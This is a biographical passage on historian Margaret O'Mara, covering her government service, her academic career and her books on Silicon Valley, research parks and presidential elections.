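# Margaret O'Mara: historian of Silicon Valley and American politics

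## Education, government service and academic career

Margaret O'Mara (born 1970) is an American historian at the University of Washington in Seattle, where she holds the Scott and Dorothy Bullitt Chair of American History. She studies how government money, law and party politics shaped the computing industry, and how that industry changed politics. She has written two books on high technology, *Cities of Knowledge* (2005) and *The Code* (2019), and one on presidential elections, *Pivotal Tuesdays* (2015). Before she became a historian, she worked for about four years in the Clinton administration.

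People who debate technology policy consult O'Mara because much of the debate depends on history. In *The Past and Future of Big Tech*, a Scholars Strategy Network podcast interview recorded in 2021, she said that government had been involved in Silicon Valley at every step, as funder, customer and partner, and that new rules should start from that fact. She was responding to an argument often made by investors and executives who oppose regulation, that the Valley succeeded because government left it alone. By then she had been writing about the Valley for more than twenty years. For most of that time, she recalled, people who heard that she studied both technology and politics saw no story in the combination.

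Reporters now ask O'Mara to comment on current news. Her *Speaking & media* lists a February 2025 *Marketplace* radio segment on whether the Chinese company DeepSeek would disrupt America's lead in AI, and an NPR segment that November on "996", the practice of working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. *Seattle and San Francisco* (Bishop, 2026) introduces a live podcast recording, released in October, in which she and the journalists John Cook and Jonathan Weber discussed the tech industry's quarrels with the two cities and what the AI boom means for both.

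O'Mara called herself a political and economic historian in *Investigating Technology and the Remaking of America*, a History News Network interview about her career. She said that scholars trained in the history of science understand the technology itself in much more detail. She is therefore more authoritative on money, institutions and politics than on how the machines work.

### Little Rock, Northwestern and the 1992 campaign

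O'Mara grew up in Little Rock, Arkansas, a city small enough that she knew Bill Clinton, then governor, as a neighbor. She attended Little Rock Central High School. In 1957, an earlier governor had called out the National Guard to keep nine Black students from enrolling there, and President Eisenhower had sent federal troops to get them in. Thirty years later, while O'Mara was a student at the school, the nine returned as a group for the first time. She counts that visit among the experiences that formed her, though she did not see it that way at the time.

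O'Mara first became interested in Northwestern University, outside Chicago, because of its theater program, but she had dropped the idea of studying theater by the time she applied. She majored in English, added history when she noticed that it was what she liked in the literature, and received her B.A. in 1992. Corporate recruiters did not hire her, so she went to work for the Clinton/Gore campaign.

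Her first job there was in the correspondence office, where she ran the autopen, a machine that signs the candidate's name on letters. She moved on to field operations and spent the last month before the election in Michigan. After the victory she returned to Little Rock as a junior assistant on the transition's economic policy team. She mostly proofread and copy edited, but she also helped prepare the content for the December 1992 meeting at which Clinton and Gore asked business leaders and economists what to do about the economy. There she began to learn who the important people in American business were.

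### In the Clinton administration

O'Mara held four federal posts between 1993 and 1997, two of which overlapped, according to her University of Washington curriculum vitae. She began in 1993 as a special assistant at the National Economic Council, the White House body that coordinates economic policy, and in the Office of Presidential Personnel. She remembers the West Wing as glamorous, with Rose Garden ceremonies and a good badge, but also rather empty, with days spent answering the phone and carrying memos between offices.

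She wanted more substantive work and found it at the Department of Health and Human Services, where she was an intergovernmental affairs specialist in Secretary Donna Shalala's office from 1993 to 1995. Her work involved dealing with states and cities. The federal government paid for much of Medicaid, the health insurance program for poor people, and Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the cash welfare program that Congress replaced in 1996, but the states ran both programs. A policy aide in that office saw how a federal law changes before it reaches the people it concerns. O'Mara has called the job an incredible education in how policymaking works.

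From 1995 to 1997 O'Mara was a policy analyst on the Empowerment Zone Task Force in the office of Vice President Al Gore. She worked on poor neighborhoods rather than technology, although Gore was the administration's great enthusiast for the internet. In 1996 and 1997 she was also a special assistant in the Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Some online biographies date the Gore job to 1994–1996, but the dates given here come from her curriculum vitae, which is the better authority.

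An empowerment zone was a distressed area that the federal government chose for grants, tax breaks and attention from many agencies at once. Congress created the program in August 1993, according to GAO's *Economic Development in Empowerment Zones*, a report by Congress's auditors. As O'Mara explains the idea, lenders had redlined many city neighborhoods, writing off whole districts as bad risks, and the program was meant to bring capital back. Part of the help went to local organizations trying to rebuild their communities, and the tax incentives were for private investors.

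Communities had to compete for it. Each candidate had to meet tests of poverty and distress and write a strategic plan for its own revival. Under the rules set out in the White House's *The Empowerment Zone and Enterprise Community Program*, the housing secretary could choose up to six urban zones and the agriculture secretary up to three rural ones. Another 95 places could become "enterprise communities", which received smaller benefits. Both secretaries had to consult a board that Gore chaired. Clinton (1993), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, directed the agencies to coordinate their aid inside each zone and to consult the board about exempting zones from federal rules.

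Applications closed in June 1994, and Clinton congratulated the winners that December in *Remarks on Empowerment Zones and Enterprise Communities* (1994). O'Mara therefore joined the task force after the first winners had been chosen, when they had to carry out their plans. GAO's *Status of Urban Empowerment Zones* (1996) lists six urban zones, in Atlanta, Baltimore, Chicago, Detroit, New York, and one shared by Philadelphia and Camden, New Jersey. Each urban zone received a $100 million grant and each rural zone $40 million, plus tax incentives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Empowerment Zones, Enterprise Communities, and Renewal Communities*.

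It is hard to say whether the empowerment zone program worked. In a 1997 press release, *Gore, Cuomo Seek New Empowerment Zones*, Gore and Housing Secretary Andrew Cuomo credited it with thousands of jobs and counted more than $2 billion of new private investment in the six urban zones. But they were the program's sponsors and were asking for more zones, and their totals did not separate what the program caused from what would have happened anyway during a national boom. GAO's *Empowerment Zone and Enterprise Community Program* (2006) found improvements in the communities but no clear effect of the program. By then the first-round communities had spent 85 percent of $1 billion in grants, mostly on community development such as education and housing.

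O'Mara told History News Network that it was still unclear whether her old program had worked, and that historians were finding "rather problematic and mixed results". She also raised the problem that investment in a poor district may push out the people who live there. She came away from those years believing that most people in power are human beings trying to figure things out, who sometimes decide well and sometimes badly. She says this view still shapes how she writes and teaches.

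### Graduate school and the turn to technology

O'Mara described Washington as "all reactive", a place where people rushed from one event to the next and had no time to ask how policies had come about. In 1997 she left to study history at the University of Pennsylvania. She did not plan to become a professor, since she thought academic life would cut her off from public debate. She intended to return to Washington with her doctorate and make a career in policy.

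For the first year she continued some policy work as a guest scholar at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. There she wrote a discussion paper, *Barriers to Work* (1998), under the name she then used, Margaret Pugh. *Barriers to Work* examined a problem with the 1996 welfare law, which required recipients to find jobs within a time limit. In many metropolitan areas the entry-level jobs had moved to the suburbs while most poor people still lived in the central city, and the buses often did not reach the jobs or run at the right hours. Scholars call this gap "spatial mismatch". The paper opened with a newspaper's account of a Detroit woman who took two buses and two hours to reach an evening job cleaning suburban offices, a trip that would have taken 25 minutes by car.

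Pugh proposed an index to rank metropolitan areas by the severity of the mismatch, and tentatively sorted five cities. She wanted the federal government to direct a new $750 million transport program to the worst cases and tie it to existing transit, because she feared that officials rushing to meet the welfare deadlines would set up small, isolated van services. She wrote that the transport trouble was "a problem of place, not of people", and thought the long-term goal should be to bring jobs and homes closer together rather than to increase mobility. Governments should do this by controlling sprawl, building affordable housing in the suburbs and strengthening city economies, and in the meantime help more poor workers own cars.

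At Pennsylvania she worked with Michael B. Katz, a leading historian of poverty, and expected to continue working on poverty herself. She planned a dissertation on suburbs, poverty and federal economic policy in the 1950s, before the War on Poverty. She found some federal programs intended to develop poor regions, such as the Area Redevelopment Act. But the largest federal influence on where the economy grew was military spending, which she calls "the Big Kahuna" and which nobody had intended as regional development. Her archival research then led her to universities, which had become engines of economic growth, to the West Coast, where she had never lived, and finally to the origins of the technology industry.

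She gave Scholars Strategy Network a similar account. She said she came to technology through political history, with a question about the economic impact of military spending, and did not at first think of the project as being about technology. Both accounts are recollections from after *The Code* had made her well known, but the Brookings paper supports the first part of each, since in 1998 she was writing about poverty, federal programs and the geography of work. Her dissertation was also concerned with geography, but it studied places where federal money helped to create jobs rather than places that jobs had left.

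O'Mara received her Ph.D. in 2002. She spent the last year of the degree on a fellowship from the Miller Center, a University of Virginia institute known for its study of the presidency. Her dissertation won the Urban History Association's award for the best dissertation of the year and became the book *Cities of Knowledge*.

### Stanford and the University of Washington

O'Mara's first academic post was at Stanford, as a postdoctoral fellow at the Bill Lane Center for the West, which studies the American West, from 2002 to 2004. She was the center's associate director from 2004 to 2007 and also an acting assistant professor of history from 2004 to 2006. Some online biographies list her as an assistant professor from 2002 to 2007, but her curriculum vitae does not support this.

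O'Mara moved to the University of Washington in 2007 as a visiting assistant professor. She became an assistant professor in 2009, seven years after her doctorate, an associate professor in 2011, and a full professor in 2017. She told History News Network that being a full professor continually amazes her because so few jobs like hers still exist.

Since 2018, O'Mara has held an endowed chair, a named post funded by a gift and usually awarded as a distinction. She was the Howard & Frances Keller Endowed Professor of History from 2018 to 2022 and has held the Bullitt Chair since 2022. Many online biographies still give the older title, including the Wilson Center's *Margaret O'Mara* page and an old Computer History Museum profile, *Margaret O'Mara*, though the museum also has a newer profile with the correct title. The University of Washington's *Margaret O'Mara* page gives the Bullitt title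 at the top but the Keller title in her photo caption.

O'Mara last updated her vitae in November 2024 and has not changed posts since. The Social Science Research Council gave her title as the Bullitt Chair when it announced her appointment to its board of directors. Grall (2026) reported the appointment and her election to the Society of American Historians in the May 2026 issue of *News Bits*, the history department's newsletter. The society chooses members for both literary merit and scholarship, and its *Announcing our 2026 Prize Winners* (2026) lists her with nonacademic writers such as Ian Frazier and Russell Shorto.

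### Fellowships, teaching and editorial work

O'Mara spent the academic year 2014–15 on research, supported by two awards. One was the Frederick Burkhardt Fellowship from the American Council of Learned Societies, which supports recently tenured humanities scholars working on large projects. The other was from the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford, which brings scholars from different disciplines together for a year of their own work. She stayed at Stanford in 2015–16 as a visiting scholar in its program in the history and philosophy of science and technology.

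In 2014 the University of Washington made her the first recipient of its Distinguished Teaching Award for Innovation with Technology. Her digital projects with students include "Waterfront Stories" and "South Lake Union Stories", which cover two Seattle districts and came out of her undergraduate course on the city. She has taught seminars on Silicon Valley, Watergate and suburbia. The doctoral dissertations she has supervised include one on New York's fiscal crisis and another on Seattle and global capitalism in the 1970s.

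O'Mara is a coauthor, with David M. Kennedy and Lizabeth Cohen, of *The American Pageant*, a widely used college textbook of United States history whose eighteenth edition appeared in 2024. Since 2022 she has been a series editor of Politics and Society in Modern America at Princeton University Press. From 2011 to 2013 she advised Seattle's Museum of History and Industry on the exhibits for its Bezos Center for Innovation, and in 2024 she joined the board of trustees of the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. She has also advised the toy company Mattel on its American Girl dolls, according to *About Margaret*.

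## Cities of Knowledge and Pivotal Tuesdays: the first two books

O'Mara wrote her dissertation during the dot-com boom and its collapse, while officials in many countries were trying to build their own Silicon Valley. The resulting book, *Cities of Knowledge* (2005), is about why high-tech industry grew up in some places and not in others that wanted it just as much. It covers 1945 to 1970, according to a summary on her University of Washington page, so it ends before the personal computer and the first appearance of the name "Silicon Valley" in print.

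O'Mara uses "city of knowledge" to mean a planned community of laboratories, high-tech companies and scientists' homes, with a research university at its center. She describes the policy behind it as the work of a strong state that appeared weak. Americans wanted to win the Cold War without a large central bureaucracy, so the federal government supplied the money and let universities and companies decide much of how to spend it. Many of the people who benefited never noticed the subsidy.

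### Money, dispersal and land

Before the Second World War, private companies did most of the country's research on new technology, and universities tended to distrust federal money. The war changed that. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run the government's wartime research, argued for a permanent federal foundation controlled by scientists, and during the Cold War the government kept funding research while leaving researchers a good deal of freedom. Heppler (2015), a historian who published notes on *Cities of Knowledge*, records O'Mara's figures for this spending. Federal spending on research and development more than tripled between 1950 and 1955, to over $3.3 billion, and by 1957 federal funds covered 61 percent of the electronics industry's research. Spending on basic research, which is done without an immediate use in mind, rose from $286 million in 1955 to nearly $1.6 billion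 in 1965, partly because of the shock of the Soviet satellite Sputnik.

Most universities had little part in this. In 1963 one official estimated that only a hundred of the nation's two thousand colleges and universities took part in federal research programs. California's campuses received 28.6 percent of the $1.5 billion that went to campuses for science that year, about twice the Midwest's share. Agencies preferred universities that could already do the work, and powerful members of Congress from the South and the Pacific West steered military spending to their own regions.

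The atomic bomb helped determine where defense work went within a metropolitan area. Military planners feared that one attack could destroy an industry concentrated in a single city center. In the National Security Act of 1947, Congress created a board whose duties included the "strategic relocation" of industries, and the military came to favor suburban companies when it awarded defense contracts. Dispersal might have failed if civil defense had been the only reason for it. But companies, developers and home buyers were already moving out, and local business groups welcomed the argument that a move that suited them also helped national security.

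Universities then became land developers. American colleges had long favored green, secluded sites, believing that quiet helped people think, and corporations had chosen similar sites for their laboratories. General Electric, for example, opened Nela Park outside Cleveland in 1913. The number of industrial parks grew from 33 in 1940 to 302 in 1957. A research park, which sets land aside for laboratories and technology companies, differed from an industrial park mainly in its ties to a university, which could choose the tenants if it owned the land.

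### Stanford, Philadelphia and Atlanta

O'Mara compares three universities that tried this. Stanford began with the biggest advantage in land, with more than 8,000 acres on the San Francisco Peninsula. Its founder had forbidden it to sell the property, so it had to find tenants. But in 1945 it was still a regional university, and Frederick Terman, the dean of engineering and a former student of Bush, said that it had come out of the war "an underprivileged institution". That year Stanford became one of the first universities to open a Washington office. Its income from federal grants rose from less than $2 million in 1951 to $8.3 million in 1960. Most of the money came from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, and most of it went to engineering.

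The Stanford Industrial Park opened in the early 1950s. Administrators wanted Palo Alto, the prosperous town next door, to accept factories, so they made the factories look like a campus. Buildings had to be low and separated from the road by a ninety-foot strip of green, with parking hidden at the back. The university vetted companies and approved alterations. Tenants included Hewlett-Packard, General Electric and Lockheed. The park grew from 42 firms and about 12,000 workers in 1963 to 60 firms and 18,000 workers in 1969. It earned Stanford more than $13 million net between 1955 and 1968. Elsewhere on its land, the university built a shopping center and houses too expensive for blue-collar families and most of the middle class.

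But some of the park's neighbors were unhappy with it. Residents complained to Stanford's president in 1962 that acid fumes from Varian Associates, an electronics company in the park, were damaging their trees and cars. Another resident wrote that a federal agent came every month to pick leaves from the shrubs and test them for radioactivity. When Stanford proposed in 1960 to extend the park into the foothills, its president received about 400 letters against the plan and 50 for it, and the wife of one of Varian's founders urged people to vote no. Stanford won the referendum easily, but it scaled back its building plans and eventually dropped the word "Industrial" from the park's name. In the next dispute, over an expressway to carry the park's traffic, a Stanford official quietly helped create the citizens' group that supported the road.

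*Penn's Great Expansion* (Puckett, 2013) describes the University of Pennsylvania's campus in 1948 as a tangle of city streets and trolley lines, with a state highway cutting through the middle. The university had scientific talent, including the engineers who had built ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, for the Army. But Philadelphia was losing factories and middle-class residents, and some people feared that the university would follow them to the suburbs. It stayed, and in 1959 it joined nearby colleges and hospitals in forming the West Philadelphia Corporation, whose main project was a research park called the University City Science Center.

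To get land, the partners used urban renewal, the federal program that paid cities to clear districts they judged run-down. The site they wanted included a mostly poor Black neighborhood known as the Black Bottom. A University of Pennsylvania history project places the Science Center at the heart of the renewal zone that displaced these residents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) puts the neighborhood's population at 3,423, and The Pennsylvania Gazette's *University City Stories* gives the cleared area as 83 acres. O'Mara wrote that Philadelphia's leaders had aimed their strategy at white professionals and firms that were already leaving the city.

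The Science Center was built, and it survives. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *University City Science Center* calls it the nation's first urban research park and counts sixteen buildings on seventeen acres. But it did not make Philadelphia a technology capital. Wilson (2005), in a review of *Cities of Knowledge*, wrote that the center had no tenants comparable to Stanford's. O'Mara puts much of the blame on forces that no university could have stopped, above all the decline of manufacturing and the move of jobs and people to the suburbs and the South and West. She also blames the plan itself. In an interview with Technical.ly, a Philadelphia technology news site, she said that the city and the university had wanted high-tech industry partly to halt racial and economic change in West Philadelphia, and that using it to solve other urban problems generally fails.

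Atlanta is the more awkward case for her, because Georgia received plenty of Pentagon money. Local politicians seem to have been the first to push for a "science city" there, hoping to build on Georgia Tech, a public engineering school near downtown. The school started well below Stanford in scientific standing and had to work within a state university system. City leaders, state leaders and the school's administrators wanted different things. Tropics of Meta's *Looking for the City of Knowledge* (2011), a review essay, adds that working-class residents, white and Black, resisted the campus's expansion, and that Atlanta's leaders preferred a sprawling metropolis of separate suburbs to a single science district. The city prospered in media and business services instead. Georgia Tech did eventually expand. By 1970 it had bought property in the Home Park neighborhood and removed streets to make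 room for buildings, according to Georgia Tech's *Engineering a New South* (2025), and in 2001 it began Technology Square, a research park it developed with private partners.

All three universities met opposition, so opposition alone cannot explain the results. Stanford's opponents were mostly educated homeowners, the kind of people the park was meant to attract, and Stanford could offer them wider lawns and better-shaded lights. The Philadelphia plan required people to lose their homes. O'Mara counts the wealth and whiteness of the Peninsula suburbs among Stanford's advantages, an uncomfortable finding for anyone who wants to use the area as a model.

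### Copying Silicon Valley

O'Mara took this lesson to a wider readership in "Don't Try This at Home", an article in the September/October 2010 issue of *Foreign Policy*. Her comparison implies that visitors could copy Stanford's buildings and lawns, as many did, but not the conditions that made it succeed. Stanford was the sole owner of thousands of open acres in a rich suburb, its region received heavy military spending, and government science was going through the largest expansion the country had seen.

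Wilson lists four lessons for governments from the last chapter of *Cities of Knowledge*. A place needs a lot of money, a powerful university, and control over land in the right location, and it must treat high-tech development as the goal rather than as a means to something else. The fourth is the hardest to follow because a mayor usually has to justify public spending by the problems it will solve, so the places most eager for a research park tend to be the ones with the most other problems. Hall (2007), in *M. Pugh O'Mara, Cities of knowledge*, a review for a technology policy journal, says that behind this demand is policymakers' fear that a town that fails to become the next Silicon Valley will become the next Buffalo.

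She advised Philadelphia to build on its existing strengths, such as health and medicine. She wanted the city to put its universities at the center, give talented people money without managing them closely, and attract people who could live anywhere. By then she thought that city life, a handicap in the 1950s, had become an advantage. This weakens any reading of the book as a case for suburbs, since suburban land helped because scientists and engineers of that generation wanted to live there, and later ones had different tastes.

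O'Mara also did not think Silicon Valley would keep its lead forever. Her later essay *Everyone Wanted To Be Silicon Valley* (2020) compared it to Renaissance Florence and Detroit in the age of the automobile, capitals of innovation that other places eventually overtook.

### Saxenian's explanation and the reviewers' objections

The best-known rival account came from AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies at Berkeley. Her mid-1990s book *Regional Advantage* compared the Valley with Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. Both had a great engineering university and a long history of military funding, yet the Valley pulled ahead in the 1980s. Saxenian attributed this to business culture. Engineers in the Valley changed jobs often and discussed their work with friends at rival companies, and firms relied on specialized suppliers nearby. The big Boston companies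 did more of the work in-house, expected loyalty and kept their secrets.

O'Mara (2020), in *The Metropole Bookshelf*, called Saxenian's book "still terrific", but recalled that nothing on her shelf as a graduate student had connected the Valley to the country's wider political and urban history. The two accounts conflict over Boston. If federal money, a strong university and suburban land were enough, Route 128 should have kept pace with the Valley. O'Mara has no good answer, since Boston is not one of her cases, and Heppler regretted the absence of Harvard and MIT. But Saxenian's networks cannot explain Philadelphia either, because engineers can move between electronics firms only where there are enough of them.

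So the explanations fit together best as accounts of different periods. O'Mara explains which places got a high-tech industry, mostly before 1970, and Saxenian explains which of two established regions adapted better afterward. Atlanta gives some support to both. Breznitz and Taylor, in a study that Georgia Tech announced, looked at the city's later technology companies and stressed information sharing, business communities and venture capital (money invested in young companies for a share of ownership) with a real local focus. Brown and Duguid, in *Mysteries of the Region*, also explain the Valley by how people there work together. Their explanation and Saxenian's both need an account of who paid to bring those people together, which O'Mara's book covers at length.

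James Simmie reviewed the book for *Urban Studies* in 2006, Hall for a technology policy journal, and Wilson for an information science journal. Tropics of Meta raised the most serious objection, that research parks may not matter much. It cited the sociologist Stephen Appold, who found that places with parks did little better at attracting scientific industry than places without them, while having a significant university was associated with more research over time. On this view, Stanford's research park succeeded because of the university, rather than the other way around.

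The book contains a partial reply. O'Mara insists that universities were unequal and that a school's rank and its region's defense economy limited what development could do for it, which is close to Appold's finding. But Stanford was not yet a great research university in 1945, and its administrators built the park partly to make it one. The university and the park rose together with federal money. Comparing one success with two disappointments cannot show how much the park added, because the three places differed in too many ways.

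Tropics of Meta also complained that Research Triangle Park in North Carolina, perhaps the most successful park after Stanford's, gets only a passing mention. This gap matters because the Triangle, like Atlanta, was in the South and presumably had similar politics, yet it became famous. Alex Sayf Cummings later gave it a full history in *Brain Magnet*, which Kramer's *Ideas of the PMC* reviewed alongside O'Mara's *The Code*. Heppler also asked about public universities in suburbs and about medical research centers. He doubted O'Mara's claim that the fight over Stanford's foothills was partly due to environmentalism, because he saw little of that in the letters she quoted.

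In the article *Beyond town and gown*, O'Mara (2012) returned to the Philadelphia problem and argued that the urban crisis of the 1960s continued to shape how city universities developed land and dealt with their neighbors.

### Pivotal Tuesdays

O'Mara's second book, *Pivotal Tuesdays: Four Elections That Shaped the Twentieth Century*, covers the presidential elections of 1912, 1932, 1968 and 1992. She first presented the subject in a televised University of Washington lecture series in October 2012, and the University of Pennsylvania Press published the book in August 2015. She uses the four elections to follow the country from the industrial factory to the microchip (O'Mara, 2015). Although the two books have different subjects, in both *Pivotal Tuesdays* and *Cities of Knowledge* she asks what politics had to do with a change in the economy.

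The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Author-historian visits LR, reviews 4 historic elections* reported that O'Mara told an audience in Little Rock that elections are more than "funny sideshows" because they reflect what is happening in the country. She chose the book's four elections on the same basis. In UW News' *Pivotal Tuesdays* (2015), an interview about the book, she named changes that still hold in this century: parties that redefine themselves, the rise of progressives, outsiders who disrupt the two-party contest, and a changing press.

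The 1912 election had all of these. Theodore Roosevelt, a Republican who had left the White House in 1909, challenged his successor, William Howard Taft, for the party's nomination. Roosevelt won most of the state primaries, then a new way for voters rather than party bosses to choose delegates, but Taft controlled the party organization and won the nomination. Roosevelt's supporters walked out and founded the Progressive Party. The Democrats nominated Woodrow Wilson, the governor of New Jersey, and the Socialists ran Eugene Debs, a labor leader.

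Much of the argument was about the trusts, the giant companies that had come to dominate oil, steel and other industries since the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. Roosevelt thought big companies were here to stay and wanted a strong federal commission to regulate them. Woodrow Wilson wanted to restore competition through antitrust law. Debs wanted public ownership. Taft, whose administration had sued more trusts than Roosevelt's, was left defending the courts and the constitution.

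Woodrow Wilson won 435 of the 531 electoral votes with only 42 percent of the popular vote, because the Republicans had split. Roosevelt came second with 27 percent, Taft third with 23, and Debs took 6. Wilson signed a stronger antitrust law and created the Federal Trade Commission, which owed something to Roosevelt's program. A third party can therefore lose an election and still influence the winner's policies. Roosevelt had spent years cultivating reporters, and he used the newspapers to appeal directly to voters, bypassing his party's leaders. In 2015, a month after the book appeared, *Time* published O'Mara's article "What Donald Trump Has in Common with Teddy Roosevelt".

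The other three elections vary the pattern. In 1932, during the Depression, Franklin Roosevelt won a majority with no strong third candidate in the race, and the Democrats became the party of active federal government. In 1968 George Wallace, a segregationist who ran outside the two parties, carried five Southern states. Americans watched that campaign on television, along with the war in Vietnam and the riots at home. In 1992 the businessman Ross Perot, who had offered himself as a candidate on a cable talk show, got 19 percent of the vote but no electoral votes. Richard Nixon in 1968 and Bill Clinton in 1992 each won with about 43 percent of the vote.

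O'Mara worked on Clinton's 1992 campaign, and the last part of the book covers his victory. The work gave her a feel for how a campaign runs from day to day. It also gave her a personal stake in that election, which is a reason to read her account of it more carefully than her accounts of the others.

Two academic journals reviewed *Pivotal Tuesdays* in the spring of 2017. *Margaret O'Mara, Pivotal Tuesdays* (Brownell, 2017), by Kathryn Cramer Brownell, a Purdue historian who studies media and politics, appeared in the *Journal of American Studies*. Robert David Johnson reviewed the book in the *American Historical Review* together with *America at the Ballot Box*, a collection of essays on elections edited by Gareth Davies and Julian Zelizer. O'Mara's choice of elections is open to objection, since many historians would put 1980, when Ronald Reagan won, ahead of 1992 as a turning point,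 and some would want 1896 or 1964. Her approach partly answers this, because she treats an election as a way into its period and does not have to show that her four mattered most. However, the subtitle makes a stronger claim, that these elections "shaped" the century.

The book also reached readers who were not historians. Wright State University in Ohio made it the common book for 2016–17, according to O'Mara's University of Washington curriculum vitae. She visited the campus in November 2016, the month Trump was first elected president.

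## The Code: a political history of Silicon Valley

After *Cities of Knowledge* came out, people kept asking O'Mara for Silicon Valley's magic formula. That book ended around 1970, so she planned a political history of the years from the 1970s to the dot-com boom. She told History News Network that she soon realized the story made no sense without the earlier decades, and later realized it had to continue to the present. *The Code: Silicon Valley and the Remaking of America* (2019) therefore runs from the 1940s to Facebook and Google. She wrote it for general readers, as the book she had wanted when she began her dissertation research in California in 1999.

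O'Mara argues that public money and public policy built the technology industry, but worked through private companies and universities. In an interview on Good Authority, a political science website, she said that how the government spent its money mattered as well as how much it spent. Washington spread the money around and made companies and universities compete for it. A founder who had beaten rivals to a contract, hired good engineers and then found other customers could sincerely believe he had done it all himself.

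In *The Code*, Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs relied on the federal government as their first big customer, on schools that trained their engineers and on tax laws that favored their investors. The familiar story of lone entrepreneurs leaves these out. But no official in Washington set out to create Silicon Valley. *How Silicon Valley Broke the Economy*, The Nation's review of the book, adds that Cold War leaders thought the market was the best way to produce new technology. O'Mara told Scholars Strategy Network that "big government" should not simply get the credit. She calls the result a very American mixture, and borrows the political scientists' phrase "submerged state" for government that people benefit from without seeing it.

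### Sources and characters

Technology companies focused on the future save few of their papers, and the big ones that keep archives often close them to outsiders, so O'Mara had to assemble her own. She relied on oral histories from the University of California, Berkeley, the Computer History Museum and the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Most of those interviewers had asked about the technology, but she also wanted to know what Palo Alto was like in 1965 or how a woman fared in the industry, so she interviewed dozens of people herself. She found almost nothing in writing about executives' lobbying trips to Washington, so she asked former politicians and the lobbyists about them. She also went through stacks of *Business Week* from 1978 to 1982. The research took almost five years, according to Penguin Random House Canada's *The Code*.

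This method risks favoring people who prospered and stayed in touch over those who failed or left. Venture capitalists paid for Berkeley's oral histories of venture capital, and O'Mara's interviewees referred her to their friends. The referrals were a good way to learn who knew whom, which was one of her aims. She tried to make up for the bias by looking for people whose voices were missing from the archives.

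The book follows its characters across decades. They include David Morgenthaler, an early venture capitalist; Ann Hardy, a programmer; Regis McKenna, who shaped Apple's image; and Ed Zschau, an executive who became a congressman. O'Mara groups the chapters into acts with names such as "Start up", "Product launch" and "Go public", according to the contents list in Schlow Library's *The code*. She introduces newcomers in short sections called "Arrivals".

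### Contracts, chips and venture capital

The story of the scrappy start-up usually begins with Fairchild Semiconductor. In 1957 eight young engineers left William Shockley, a Nobel Prize-winning inventor of the transistor and a terrible boss, and found outside money to start a rival company. O'Mara points out that they agreed to incorporate in early autumn, shortly before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October. Rockets and missiles needed small, light, powerful electronics, which Fairchild made. Government contracts supplied the vast majority of its business for its first few years. NASA used its chips in the Apollo program, and the Defense Department put them in Minuteman nuclear missiles. These large orders drove down the price until ordinary companies could afford chips.

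The Nation's *How Silicon Valley Hacked the Economy*, an earlier article on the industry's politics, describes how the companies lobbied for military contracts while presenting themselves as patriots. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tightened purchasing in the 1960s, they called it the "McNamara Depression" and hurried to find civilian customers. Lockheed, a defense contractor that built missiles and spacecraft, remained the Valley's largest employer through the 1980s. Its work was too secret for magazine covers, so the public saw the commercial companies and overlooked Lockheed.

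Government policy also helped supply the Valley with skilled workers. *Silicon Valley*, a review by the historian of technology McCray (2019), stresses O'Mara's point that federal support for education may have mattered even more than military research. After Sputnik, Congress spent tens of millions of dollars on classrooms and university courses, and California charged residents almost nothing to attend its public universities. In 1965 Congress ended racial quotas on immigration, and many engineers from India, China and elsewhere later came to the Valley.

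Venture capital also had federal help. A 1958 law created small business investment companies, which could borrow three dollars from the government at its own low interest rate for every dollar they raised. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, helped pass it. But O'Mara is more interested in what the investors did besides providing money. They brought in experienced managers and introduced founders to marketers and to law firms that knew how to set up a company run by two 22-year-olds. Mike Markkula, who had made his money at Intel, did much of this for Apple. Two of Fairchild's eight founders had started Intel, and another had helped start the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, so the people who got rich from one company often helped build the next.

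### The capital gains tax cut of 1978

A capital gain is the profit from selling an asset, such as shares in a company. Founders and venture investors hope to make most of their money this way, so they care about the tax on it. Before 1969, an individual paid at most 25 percent on long-term gains, according to Williams's *A Review of the Capital Gains Tax Proposals* (1978). Congress then limited that ceiling to the first $50,000 of gains and raised the tax in other ways. Campaigners for a cut put the top rate in 1978 at 49 percent, while the Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Taxes, Innovation and Growth* (1999) lists it as 35 percent. The higher figure includes the effect of other tax rules on some wealthy people.

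Zschau, who then ran a computer equipment company, led the industry's campaign as chairman of the American Electronics Association. He commissioned a study that found young companies that raised money by selling shares created jobs faster than mature ones. In March 1978 he took his case to William Steiger, a Republican from Wisconsin on the House committee that writes tax law. Steiger proposed a top rate of 28 percent. His chances looked poor because Democrats held 25 of the committee's 37 seats and President Carter wanted to raise the tax.

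Zschau and his allies repeatedly visited the Capitol to win over Democrats. Zschau passed around a recording of himself singing his own song, "The Old Risk Capital Blues". The campaigners talked about jobs and small business rather than investors' profits. On *Capital Gains Tax*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, a supporter of the amendment read out a letter from a 75-year-old in Kansas who would have to sell a house.

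On August 10 the House voted 240 to 177 against a Republican motion to cut everyone's income tax by about a third, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 1307*. The House kept a capital gains cut in the bill. Congress finished work on the bill in October, and Carter signed it on November 6, with the top capital gains rate at 28 percent. Congress lowered that rate to 20 percent in 1981.

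This is impressive evidence of political influence. In about eight months, the electronics industry and its allies got a Democratic Congress to do the opposite of what a Democratic president wanted. But they had a lot of help, because a tax revolt was spreading across the country and other lobbies wanted the same cut. Although the Valley's start-ups gave Congress an attractive reason to pass the tax cut, most of the benefit went to other people. The Congressional Research Service found that only a small share of capital gains comes from new technology companies. Much of the rest comes from real estate and the shares of mature companies.

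The economic effect is much less certain. Lucier (2026), in *The Forgotten Lawmaker Behind the Venture Capital Revolution*, an admiring account of Steiger, credits the cut with triggering a venture capital boom. Venture capital did boom. Poterba (1988), in *Venture Capital and Capital Gains Taxation*, found that new commitments, in 1987 dollars, averaged $380 million in 1976–78, $1.01 billion in 1979–81 and $3.93 billion in 1982–84.

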